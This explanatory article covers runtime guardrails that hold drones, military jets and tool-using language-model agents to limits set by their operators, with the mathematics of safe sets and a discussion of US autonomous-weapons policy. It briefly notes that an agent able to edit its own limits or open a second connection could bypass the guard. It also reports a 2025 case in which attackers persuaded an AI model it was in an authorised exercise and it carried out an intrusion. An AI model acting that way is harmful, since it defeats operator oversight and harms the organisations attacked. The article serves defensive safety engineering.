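# Runtime guardrails that keep autonomous agents within operator-set limits

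## What a runtime guardrail is and why agents need one

A runtime guardrail is a separate check that inspects each of an autonomous agent's actions before it takes effect, and stops or changes any action that would break a limit set by the agent's operator. Engineers have fitted such checks to aircraft, spacecraft and cars, and more recently to language models that send email, move money and edit files. For language models, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes guardrails as monitors that "block, rewrite, or escalate" a proposed action before it executes. The aerospace version is older and is called run time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, find its basic design in a 1998 paper on control systems. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) formally connects the two lines of work and builds a language-model guardrail using methods from control engineering.

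The agent is the system that chooses actions, such as a neural network flying an aircraft or a language model using software tools. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its limits. A limit, or action bound, restricts what the agent may do or which states it may enter, such as certain positions, speeds or account balances. The guard is a separate component that checks the agent's actions during operation and can stop or change them.

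Suppose a farmer sends a drone to photograph a field and wants it to stay over that field. The software that flies the drone is the agent, the farmer is the operator, and the edge of the field is the limit. NASA's Langley Research Center built a guard called Safeguard for a very similar job. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe it in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* as a small unit that an operator can mount on almost any drone and that takes no part in ordinary flying.

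### One cycle, and the parts that carry it out

The drone's autopilot proposes a command, such as flying east at ten metres per second. The guard uses the drone's measured position and speed to calculate whether the command would carry it past the edge of the field. When the drone is in the middle of the field, the guard passes the command to the motors unchanged. Near the eastern fence, it changes the command or replaces it with a fallback prepared in advance. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new measurements.

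*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the guard as a function that takes the state $x$ and the agent's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ and returns $u_{\text{act}}$, the command sent to, say, a drone's motors. The function must first keep the state within the limits and then, as far as that allows, keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close as possible to $u_{\text{des}}$. A guard that grounded the drone at the first gust of wind would keep it within the limits but would override the agent more than necessary.

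A software agent goes through the same cycle with tool calls, which are requests to run a command, change a file or make a payment. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model proposes an action such as a refund, and a separate program checks whether a formal policy allows it. If not, the program either repairs the call or returns it to the model for correction. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives a simple example of a limit, a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. The relevant state is then a running total of the day's transfers to that recipient.

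A runtime guardrail needs five parts. The first is a set of written limits. Safeguard's operator, for example, loads a closed polygon with a floor and a ceiling altitude before take-off. The second is a source of information about the current state, for which Safeguard uses its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. The third is a monitor that compares the state with the limits, and the fourth is an intervention that acts on the result. The fifth is a fallback, a simple behaviour approved in advance for use when the agent's own action is unacceptable.

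Safeguard's monitor has to act before a drone reaches the fence, because the drone keeps moving after its motors stop. For example, a drone flying 50 metres up at 10 metres per second would fall for a little over three seconds after losing power and, ignoring air resistance, land about 32 metres further on. Safeguard continually recalculates the greatest distance the drone could travel after a power cut and draws a line that far inside the fence. If the drone crosses the line, Safeguard signals for the flight to end. A second line lies further in, by a factor the operator chooses, and crossing it triggers a warning to the autopilot so it can turn back. Cutting the motors is an acceptable fallback over an empty field, but near people Dill and colleagues suggest also opening a parachute.

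In F3269, ASTM International's aviation standard for run time assurance, the agent is called the "complex function" and the fallback the "recovery function". An "input manager" checks the incoming data, and a switch selects which function's command goes through. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every situation in which the agent may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer builds it or forbids the agent to operate in that situation.

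Guards intervene in three ways. A guard can disconnect the agent and return the vehicle to its ordinary controls. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes cut-offs that do this on the US Air Force's X-62A test jet. A guard can also switch to a prepared fallback until the danger has passed, as Auto GCAS does when it pulls an F-16 out of a dive towards the ground. Or it can change the command only as much as the limit requires, so that the farmer's drone flies along the fence and keeps taking photographs.

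### Why training and advance testing fall short

The farmer's supplier could train the autopilot to respect the fence and then test it. During training, the agent tries actions in simulation thousands or millions of times, and a penalty for crossing the fence makes crossings rarer in the situations simulated. Nothing in this procedure limits what the network will do in a wind, or with a sensor fault, that it has never met. Language models have the same weakness. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents an external checker for tool calls, treats safety training as a complement to the checker, because the checker catches mistakes that a trained model still makes. A guard acts on whatever the agent proposes, however well or badly training has shaped those proposals.

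Testing is limited by how rare a catastrophic failure has to be. In civil aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for large airliners, states that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number goes back to Concorde. British regulators assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed all systems together one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that there were at most a hundred ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share. One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single kind of failure, and the accident rate of a whole aircraft can be higher. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead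 to a catastrophe, however low its estimated probability.

No test programme can confirm such a figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running ten thousand copies in parallel until the first failure would take 114 years. (This example is ten times stricter than the airliner figure, for which both test times would be a tenth as long.) Stopping at the first failure also gives a very poor estimate, and a better one takes longer. For autonomous control, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite a requirement of possibly hundreds of billions of hours.

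Repairing faults during testing does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of steadily improving reliability to data from six programs. Under the model, one program needed 23 bugs removed, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested much faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not apply to the drone, because a flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second.

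The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It accepts development assurance instead, a documented process that ties a design to stated requirements and checks the design against them. Little about a neural network can be documented this way, because training sets its weights and no engineer can identify the ones that implement a requirement such as "stay in the field".

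### Verifying the guard instead of the agent

Run time assurance requires proving a much simpler check instead of proving the agent itself. Safeguard checks whether a drone is inside a polygon, which is far easier to prove correct than an autopilot's ability to fly well in every wind. It uses two methods. One draws a ray outward from the drone and counts how often the ray crosses the boundary; an odd count means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, report that NASA verified the boundary algorithms with a tool for machine-checked proofs, and that this work exposed awkward field shapes that the algorithms then had to handle.

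The proof does not involve the autopilot, so it still holds if the supplier switches to a larger neural network, provided that the drone coasts and falls as before. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues make the general point that the guard gets no harder to check as the agent grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the check when the agent changes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of F3269, lists this as one of the method's benefits, since developers can upgrade the agent after certification with little new approval work. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as a precedent. The airliner runs a complex controller for performance alongside a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the range of flight conditions of the earlier, simpler design.

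Regulators have so far handled unproven drone autopilots mostly by restricting where people may fly them, for instance within sight and below 400 feet. Dill and colleagues argue that a trustworthy guard could replace some of these restrictions. If the guard reliably keeps the drone over empty land, regulators can set less strict requirements for everything else on board.

Safety then has to be proven through the guard, because it could not be proven for the agent. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the guard's parts need the same level of assurance that the agent would otherwise have needed for its job. The proof also relies on a model of the drone, and it no longer holds if the real drone behaves very differently. It covers only the written limits, so a drone could stay inside the field and still fail to photograph it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add that some confidence in the agent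 is still necessary. This seems right, since an autopilot that heads for the fence every few minutes creates many more chances for a flaw in the guard to let the drone cross it.

### Independence and the final say

The argument holds only if the guard keeps working when the agent fails. Many commercial drones come with a geofence, a boundary the vehicle may not cross, but Dill and colleagues point out that the geofence software typically shares the autopilot's processor, operating system and sensors. If the autopilot crashes, the geofence crashes too, which is the kind of single failure that the airliner rules exclude.

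A less obvious failure can occur when the geofence and the autopilot share sensors. If a faulty satellite fix places the drone fifty metres west of its true position, the autopilot can fly it over the eastern fence without the geofence detecting the crossing. A second satellite receiver helps only partly, because blocked or reflected signals can cause errors in both. Young and colleagues therefore gave Safeguard an additional positioning system that uses transmitters on the ground.

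An independent guard may still read the agent's output, and must do so if it modifies commands. But it must treat that output as data that could be wrong or malformed. While the second edition of F3269 was in draft, its working group was still discussing whether the agent's commands should pass through the input manager before the monitor used them.

The guard also needs the final say over the actuators or tools. According to *Certified Control*, designers can rely on a separate safety controller only if it can veto the main controller's output. Safeguard has two output lines for this reason. The warning line usually runs to the autopilot, which may or may not react properly, and the terminate line runs to a separate, highly reliable mechanism that can cut the motors without relying on the autopilot. For a software agent, the same requirement means that every route to the bank account or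 the file system has to pass through the guard. An agent that can open a second connection, or edit the file that holds its limits, can get around the guard.

### Human approval and off switches

An operator could also approve each action personally. This is practical for an occasional large payment, and guards for software agents do it when they escalate a doubtful call to a person. It is impractical for a flight controller that issues ten commands a second. The FAA also does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to crew errors, so a one-in-a-billion calculation could not include a figure for the approver's reliability. With a guard, the farmer decides once, by drawing the polygon. The design can still include people, and ASTM allows a human to act as the fallback.

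An off switch stops an agent only after somebody has noticed a problem, and only if the signal gets through. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. An off switch that relied on the same command link would not have worked. Switching off the agent also leaves undecided what the aircraft does next, which a fallback specifies. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) makes the human stop part of the guardrail. An operator who wants to pause and investigate odd behaviour triggers the fallback, which keeps control until a specified condition is met. In aviation, "off switch" can also mean the control a pilot uses to turn off the guardrail, as it does in Hobbs, Mote and colleagues.

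## Turning an operator's limits into rules a machine can check

A guard cannot apply an instruction such as "stay over the field" until someone turns it into a calculation. The usual method is to write a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the vehicle meets the limit and negative when it does not. For a drone with a ceiling of 120 metres, $h$ is 120 minus the altitude in metres. At 100 metres $h$ is 20, which is also how many metres the drone can still climb, and at 130 metres $h$ is −10.

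### Altitude, load factor and fences

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives five limits for a fast jet in this form. The team later enforced such limits in flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Two of the five limits concern the load factor $N_z$, the lift on an aircraft divided by its weight. The crew feel it as g-force, and in steady level flight it is 1. The examples below assume a jet flying level at 20,000 feet, three kilometres inside a fence.

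| Limit | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude floor | $h = H - H_{\min}$ | Floor 18,700 ft: $h$ = 1,300 ft |
| Altitude ceiling | $h = H_{\max} - H$ | Ceiling 22,700 ft: $h$ = 2,700 ft |
| Minimum load factor | $h = N_z - N_{z,\min}$ | Minimum 0.2 g: $h$ = 0.8 g |
| Maximum load factor | $h = N_{z,\max} - N_z$ | Maximum 4 g: $h$ = 3 g |
| Straight fence | $h = \mathbf{n} \cdot (\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}_g)$ | $h$ = 3 km |

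In the fence function, $\mathbf{p}$ is the drone's position and $\mathbf{p}_g$ is any point on the fence. The normal vector $\mathbf{n}$ has length one and points at right angles to the fence, toward the permitted side. Suppose the farmer's eastern fence runs north to south, 500 metres east of the gate. In (north, east) coordinates measured from the gate, $\mathbf{n}$ is (0, −1) and $\mathbf{p}_g$ can be (0, 500). A drone at (200, 480) then has $h = 0 \times 200 + (-1) \times (-20) = 20$ metres. The 200 metres north don't affect $h$, because flying parallel to the fence doesn't change the drone's distance from it.

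The function doesn't account for speed, so it gives 20 metres whether a drone at that distance is hovering or racing towards the fence. Singletary and colleagues therefore converted the distance into the time the aircraft would take to reach the fence at its current velocity.

The designer combines several limits into one by taking the smallest of their values, $h(x) = \min_i h_i(x)$, which is zero or more exactly when all of them are. The sign of $h$ is correct even if the limits use different units, but its size can be misleading. For the jet above, the minimum is 0.8, but 0.8 g is hard to compare with 1,300 feet. If the guard should begin acting as $h$ gets small, the designer has to put the functions on a common scale first.

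The designer describes a rectangular field by taking the minimum of four values, one for each straight fence. For an L-shaped field, made of two overlapping rectangles, the designer takes the larger of the two rectangles' values, because the drone may be in either. Both operations put kinks in the function where the minimum or maximum switches from one limit to another. Many methods of computing safe commands need a smooth function, but the one that Singletary and colleagues chose also works for functions with kinks.

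### Limits on commands and limits on states

Some limits concern a quantity that the agent commands almost directly. The jet's autopilot requests a load factor, and in the model that Singletary and colleagues use, the actual load factor moves towards the requested one without overshooting, so the guard can clamp the request. If the agent requests 7 g and the limit is 4 g, the guard sends 4 g. The real aircraft follows the model only approximately, and in flight the measured load factor went past the limits by fractions of a g. An operator who cannot accept that can set the clamp slightly inside the true limit.

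Clamping load factor commands to a fixed range cannot keep the jet between its altitude floor and ceiling. A command changes how fast the nose rises or falls, the angle of the nose sets the rate of climb, and the climb changes the altitude over time. The same 2 g pull that is right in a dive may therefore be wrong just below the ceiling.

Suppose a jet is flying at 200 metres per second, 15 metres above the floor, with its nose 10 degrees below the horizon. It meets the limit, since $h$ is 15. But even an immediate 4 g pull-up loses about 21 metres before the descent stops, so the jet cannot avoid breaking the limit. Engineers therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that break no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can avoid ever breaking one. The diving jet is in the constraint set but not the safe set. An altitude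 guard has to work with the safe set, which requires prediction.

Limits on software agents also divide into limits on commands, such as a cap on a single payment, and limits on states, such as a cap on the day's total payments. Prediction is easier here than in flight because the guard can calculate the new total exactly by adding the proposed payment to the day's total so far.

### Hard limits and preferences

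Operators also have preferences that can be relaxed, such as smooth flying or taking photographs from a constant height. If the guard enforced each of these as strictly as the fence, it would reject more commands, and in a gusty wind it might have none left to send. In a flight test planned by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, a neural network steers a jet into formation with a piloted one. The guard enforces collision avoidance and the fence, while constraints that are "desirable but not required" are used only to train the network. The guard can also use a preference to choose among acceptable commands, for example by picking the one closest to the agent's own.

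### Rules about order

The limits so far apply to a single moment. "Never release before authorisation" applies to a sequence, because the same release is acceptable after an authorisation and forbidden before one. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every moment" and $\mathbf{O}$ for "now or at some earlier moment", the rule is

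$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{release} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{authorised}).$$

A guard can check rules in this form because they refer only to past events, which it can record. It cannot detect a violation of a rule such as "the drone must eventually come back", because a drone that is still out may yet return. Adding a deadline, such as "back within 30 minutes", makes the rule checkable.

Suppose the farmer's drone now carries weedkiller, and the farmer wants to approve each release. A small state machine can enforce this rule. The guard has two states and starts in Locked.

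| State | Event | Guard's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Agent requests release | Block the request | Locked |
| Locked | Farmer authorises | Start a 60-second timer | Authorised |
| Authorised | Agent requests release | Pass the request | Locked |
| Authorised | Farmer withdraws, or the timer runs out | Cancel the authorisation | Locked |

Other events change nothing. If the agent requests a release at noon, the guard blocks it. If the farmer then authorises one at 12:01 and the agent asks again 20 seconds later, the valve opens. A further request at 12:02 fails because the earlier release used up the authorisation.

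The table is stricter than the formula, under which one authorisation in April would permit every release until autumn. To draw up the table, the farmer had to decide how many releases an authorisation covers and how long it lasts. An instruction that was vague on these points would cause trouble later. If $x$ includes the guard's own state, the sequence rule is again a limit on a single moment, because it forbids any release while the guard is in Locked.

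Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that an agent's steps may each look harmless but add up to something unacceptable. One of Koch's examples is a purchasing agent that needs human approval above 5,000 euros. If a guard checked each order separately, the agent could place two 3,000-euro orders with the same supplier without approval. A running total would catch this, but someone has to anticipate order-splitting and choose the period the total covers.

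### Limits that resist the treatment

Koch also offers a test for whether a rule suits a runtime guardrail. A machine must be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule must be definite enough to need little judgment, and a review after the action must be too late to help. The rule "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" passes because the guard can look the vendor up in a list. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" fails, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

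A guard cannot directly enforce a rule about intent because it cannot observe what the person behind the agent means to do. For example, the same command can scan a company's network for weaknesses in an authorised security test or in an attack. The guard can instead check a substitute, such as whether the network is on a list of permitted targets.

Proportionality cannot be reduced to a rule a machine can check, because it requires judgment. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A programmer could write $h = k \times \text{advantage} - \text{harm}$ and a guard could compute it, but somebody would still have to use judgment to estimate both quantities and choose $k$. A machine could check a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but that ban would forbid some lawful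 attacks and permit some unlawful ones far from any hospital.

A limit on the identity of a target looks easier to check, since "attack only tanks" is a definite rule. A guard can require an image classifier to be at least 95 per cent confident that an object is a tank, but that figure usually comes from a neural network with the same weaknesses that made the guard necessary. Checking whether a target belongs to a particular group is harder still. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, even within the area it was sent to search.

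### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets some limits that a machine can check and others that are hard to check. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A guard can check time and location with functions like those above. Ending the engagement is then a fallback, and asking the operator for input is an escalation.

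The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No function exists to check that requirement. Just Security reports that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended its vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the circumstances.

The time-and-area clause does not require a developer to fit a guard. It requires "sufficient confidence" from verification and testing, which a developer could try to reach by testing the agent alone. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the earlier wording was "ensure" and calls the new wording softer. But the clause became stricter in scope, because the Department of Defense's 2012 text named a time frame but no area. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an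 unarmed test jet or an agent that breaks into computer networks.

These requirements come from the text of 25 January 2023, which may no longer be the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would reduce those risks if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

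### The runtime authority proposal

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that the directive contains a requirement but no mechanism for meeting it. He proposes "runtime authority governance", a guard that checks whether the agent has permission to act. In his view, if a weapon acts by default while a person supervises, any action it completes before the person can step in was in practice taken without authority. Oktenli would make the system pause for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort unless authorisation arrives.

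Oktenli is also concerned about persuasion. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that the permission check must sit outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware the model does not control, so that persuading the model cannot change the check.

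He would also give the agent less freedom when the stakes are higher. It could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without approval, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The guard can let the agent act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. This design adds a waiting period to the weedkiller machine, and a programmer could write it in a similar table.

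The proposal handles proportionality better than a formula would, because it leaves the judgment to a person. The guard can check whether an authorised officer has approved a strike, but not the officer's reasons or whether the approval was careful. Oktenli describes agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 300 decisions a minute, an officer who had to approve one in a hundred would face three requests a minute.

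The guard must identify a target before it can grade the stakes, and this remains a problem. For the scattered tanks, an approval with a time limit and a boundary would at least return the decision to the commander once the time ran out or the boundary was reached. Oktenli also warns that harmless steps can combine into serious harm, but none of his mechanisms clearly addresses this. Grading each action by its target still assesses actions one at a time, and a guard would need a record of earlier steps to detect harmful combinations.

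Aborting by default can also be dangerous. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks from its special senior review, and if such a defence waited for approval, it could fail to stop a missile in time. For an aircraft, an abort rule also has to specify a fallback action.

### When limits conflict, and who may change them

Suppose the farmer's drone is flying five metres inside the eastern fence when a low aircraft approaches from the west, and the only manoeuvre quick enough to avoid it leads over the fence. The drone must break one of the two limits, so the minimum of the two functions turns negative. A guard that only maximised this minimum would treat a metre beyond the fence as equal to a metre too close to the aircraft.

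When limits conflict, the guard can apply them in order of priority. It first finds the commands that avoid the collision. Among these, it keeps those that stay inside the fence or, if none do, those that cross it by the least. It then picks the command closest to the agent's. A common alternative lets the guard exceed a lower-ranked limit at a penalty. This is easier to compute, but it enforces the priority order only if the penalties are large enough.

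People have to decide which limits take priority. In the hazard analysis method that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues use, engineers often rank accidents, hazards and safety constraints by priority, drawing on regulations and the wishes of those affected. Whether to cross a geofence to avoid a collision depends largely on what lies beyond it. Crossing into an empty meadow is plainly right, but crossing over a crowded road may not be. An operator can set an inner fence that may be crossed to avoid a collision and an outer one that may not, with enough space between them for the manoeuvre.

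Tightening one limit can also make another harder to meet, even when the two don't conflict. Singletary and colleagues give the radius of a level turn as $V^2/(g \tan\phi)$, where $V$ is the speed and $\phi$ the bank angle. A steeper bank needs a higher load factor, $1/\cos\phi$. At 200 metres per second, a jet limited to 4 g can turn in a radius of about 1.05 kilometres. If the operator lowers the limit to 2 g to spare the crew, the radius grows to about 2.35 kilometres, and a jet heading straight for the fence must begin its turn about 1.3 kilometres earlier.

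Changing a limit during a mission therefore needs its own rules. The agent must have no part in the change, and Koch would give every rule a named owner who answers for it. The directive also limits what a commander may change. If a new version of an approved autonomous weapon has substantially different missions or targets, senior officials must review and approve it again, both before formal development and before fielding. The White House memorandum also requires that no company be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

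Even the rightful owner can make a change that the vehicle cannot immediately meet. If the farmer lowers the ceiling from 120 to 90 metres while the drone is at 100, $h$ falls from 20 to −10. Before applying a new limit, the guard should check whether the current state lies in the new safe set and, if not, keep the old ceiling until the drone has descended to 90 metres. Loosening a limit deserves more caution than tightening one, so an observer on the ground might reasonably be allowed to shrink the permitted area, but only the owner should be able to enlarge it.

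## Foreseeing a violation while it can still be avoided

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use the example of a car to show why a guard cannot rely on checking the present state. The car is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. Its only limit is that it must not hit the wall, so it is still within its limit. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 125 metres to stop. Like the diving jet, the car can no longer avoid a violation, whatever command it is given.

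A better check compares the distance to the wall with the distance the car needs to stop. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $a$ the braking deceleration, the function is

$$h(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

For the speeding car in Hobbs, Mote and colleagues' example, $h$ is about −124 metres. At the same speed 200 metres away, $h$ is about 75 metres, so the driver can travel another 75 metres before having to brake. At two feet, the car can stop in time only if it is moving at no more than about 7 miles per hour.

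### Staying inside a set

With one function $h_i$ for each limit, the constraint set is

$$C = \{x : h_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

For the car this means only that $d \ge 0$. The safe set is smaller, because a car moving towards the wall must also have $d \ge v^2/(2a)$. To define safe sets in general, engineers use two kinds of invariance.

A set $S$ is forward invariant under a control law if a system that starts in $S$ and follows that law never leaves it:

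$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

A control law is a rule that gives a command for every state, such as "brake fully until stopped". Under this rule the car's constraint set is not forward invariant, since a fast car near the wall leaves it. The safe set is. While the car brakes, $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$ and $v$ shrinks at the rate $a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,a = 0.$$

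The value of $h$ stays constant, and the car stops exactly $h$ metres from the wall.

A set is control invariant if at least one control law makes it forward invariant, using only commands that the vehicle can carry out. The car's safe set is control invariant because full braking keeps the car in the set from any state in it. The driver can still coast, which reduces $h$, as long as they brake before $h$ reaches zero. A guard can therefore leave the agent free inside the set and restrict it only near the edge.

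The safe set, also known as the viability kernel, is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. Guards often use a smaller control invariant set because it is easier to compute. The smaller set protects the vehicle just as well, but it is conservative, meaning that the guard intervenes earlier than it has to.

### Computing the safe set in advance

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) distinguishes explicit safe sets from implicit ones. The designer can compute an explicit safe set entirely before operation, while the guard has to evaluate an implicit one at each state during operation.

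A line of algebra describes the car's safe set. Most vehicles have no such formula, so the designer has to compute the set numerically. The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which starts from the states that break a limit and works backwards to find the states from which the system cannot avoid breaking it.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The first steers to keep its distance. The calculation treats the second as an opponent that steers towards the first and can respond instantly to whatever the first does. The opponent can also stand for wind. Wind does not react to a pilot, but the calculation has to allow for the worst possible wind for the manoeuvre the pilot has chosen.

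The computer lays a grid over all possible states and gives each grid point its present margin, here the separation minus five miles. It then steps backwards in time. At each point it finds the command that leads to the best margin a moment later, assuming the worst disturbance, and lowers the point's value if that margin is smaller. After enough steps, the points with a value of zero or less are the states from which the opponent can force a violation within the time considered. The remaining points are safe for that time. With very small steps, the calculation solves the equation

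$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) = 0,$$

where $V$ is the value at each state, $u$ the command, $d$ the disturbance and $f$ the model of how the state changes. The slope of $V$ also gives the best command for getting away from danger.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 51 grid points per variable, three variables need about 133,000 points and four need 6.8 million. The model of the X-62A that Singletary and colleagues use has eight variables: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor. Its grid would have about 46 trillion points, and storing one four-byte number for each would take about 183 terabytes.

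Faster computers have helped with small problems. Engineers used to compute a safe set once, over minutes or hours, and load it into the vehicle as a fixed table. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the set while a robot moves. A vehicle can then allow for a new obstacle or a change in the wind, which would make a fixed table wrong. But a four-variable problem with 51 points per variable took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times as long as a controller acting 30 times a second can allow. At the same speed per point, the eight-variable jet would take about 17 days. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants" and that exponential growth remains.

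Designers of larger systems can sometimes split the problem into smaller ones. For a jet in level flight near one long straight fence, for example, they can ignore its position along the fence. They can also train a neural network to approximate $V$, as the DeepReach method does. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes grids as impractical beyond about five variables and therefore builds on DeepReach. A network gives answers quickly, but Weekly and Bayen point out that they are harder to certify.

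### Simulating the fallback from the current state

The implicit method avoids the grid by checking only the state the vehicle is in or is about to enter. The guard simulates one path at a time to see whether the vehicle would stay within its limits and end up somewhere safe if the fallback took over from that state.

The designer first chooses a small set of states, called the backup set, in which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. For a car, this can be standing still away from obstacles. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs, Mote and colleagues suggest circles it can fly for as long as necessary, and safe orbits for spacecraft. The function $h_b$ is zero or positive inside the backup set.

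Let $\varphi_b(t,x)$ be the state the vehicle would reach after following the fallback from $x$ for $t$ seconds, and let $T$ be the length of the simulation. The guard computes

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big) \Big\}.$$

The first part is the smallest margin along the simulated path, and the second indicates whether the path ends in the backup set. If $h_I$ is zero or more, the fallback would keep the vehicle within the limits for $T$ seconds and bring it into the backup set, where the same fallback would keep it safe from then on.

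The set of all states with $h_I \ge 0$ is also forward invariant under the fallback. After a vehicle has followed the fallback for one second, its remaining path is one second shorter, and it can stay in the backup set for the extra second, so it still passes the test. The agent may therefore take any action that leads to another state that passes. If an action would lead to a state that fails, the guard can use the fallback instead, because it still works from the present state.

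Since $h$ is the minimum over all limits, one simulation checks them together. Checking them separately would not be enough, because a jet might be able to avoid a fence by turning right and avoid another aircraft by turning left, but have no turn that avoids both.

Theorem 1 in Singletary and colleagues' work on the X-62A proves that the set is control invariant for a model with any number of variables. Simulating 40 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second takes 400 updates of the jet's eight variables, whereas the grid would need 46 trillion points. The set is smaller than the one found by reachability, because it contains only the states from which this particular fallback keeps the jet safe, while reachability covers every possible manoeuvre.

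### A jet approaching a fence

If a jet is flying level at 200 metres per second straight at a long geofence, its fallback could be a level 180-degree turn, the manoeuvre that Singletary and colleagues used. The turn's radius is about 2,350 metres at 60 degrees of bank, which takes 2 g, and 1,090 metres at 75 degrees, which takes 3.9 g. In the flight tests, the X-62A banked to about 60 and 75 degrees at the geofence.

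The jet is closest to the fence after a quarter of a circle, when it is flying parallel to the fence and has moved one turn radius closer. The guard also needs time to detect the danger and roll the jet into the bank. If this takes two seconds and the jet keeps flying straight meanwhile, it gets another 400 metres closer.

Suppose the jet is 3,000 metres from the fence and the fallback banks at 60 degrees. In the simulation, the jet is 2,600 metres from the fence after two seconds. After about 20 seconds it is parallel to the fence and 250 metres from it, and after 39 seconds it is flying directly away. The smallest margin is 250 metres, so the state passes. If the jet starts 2,700 metres away, it crosses the fence by about 50 metres in the simulation, and the state fails. The guard has to start the turn at least 2,750 metres from the fence.

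The operator's g-limit largely determines that distance:

| Load factor limit | Steepest level bank | Turn radius | Latest start of intervention | Time to the fence if the jet flew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 g | 75° | 1,090 m | 1,490 m | 7.5 s |
| 3 g | 71° | 1,440 m | 1,840 m | 9.2 s |
| 2 g | 60° | 2,350 m | 2,750 m | 13.8 s |
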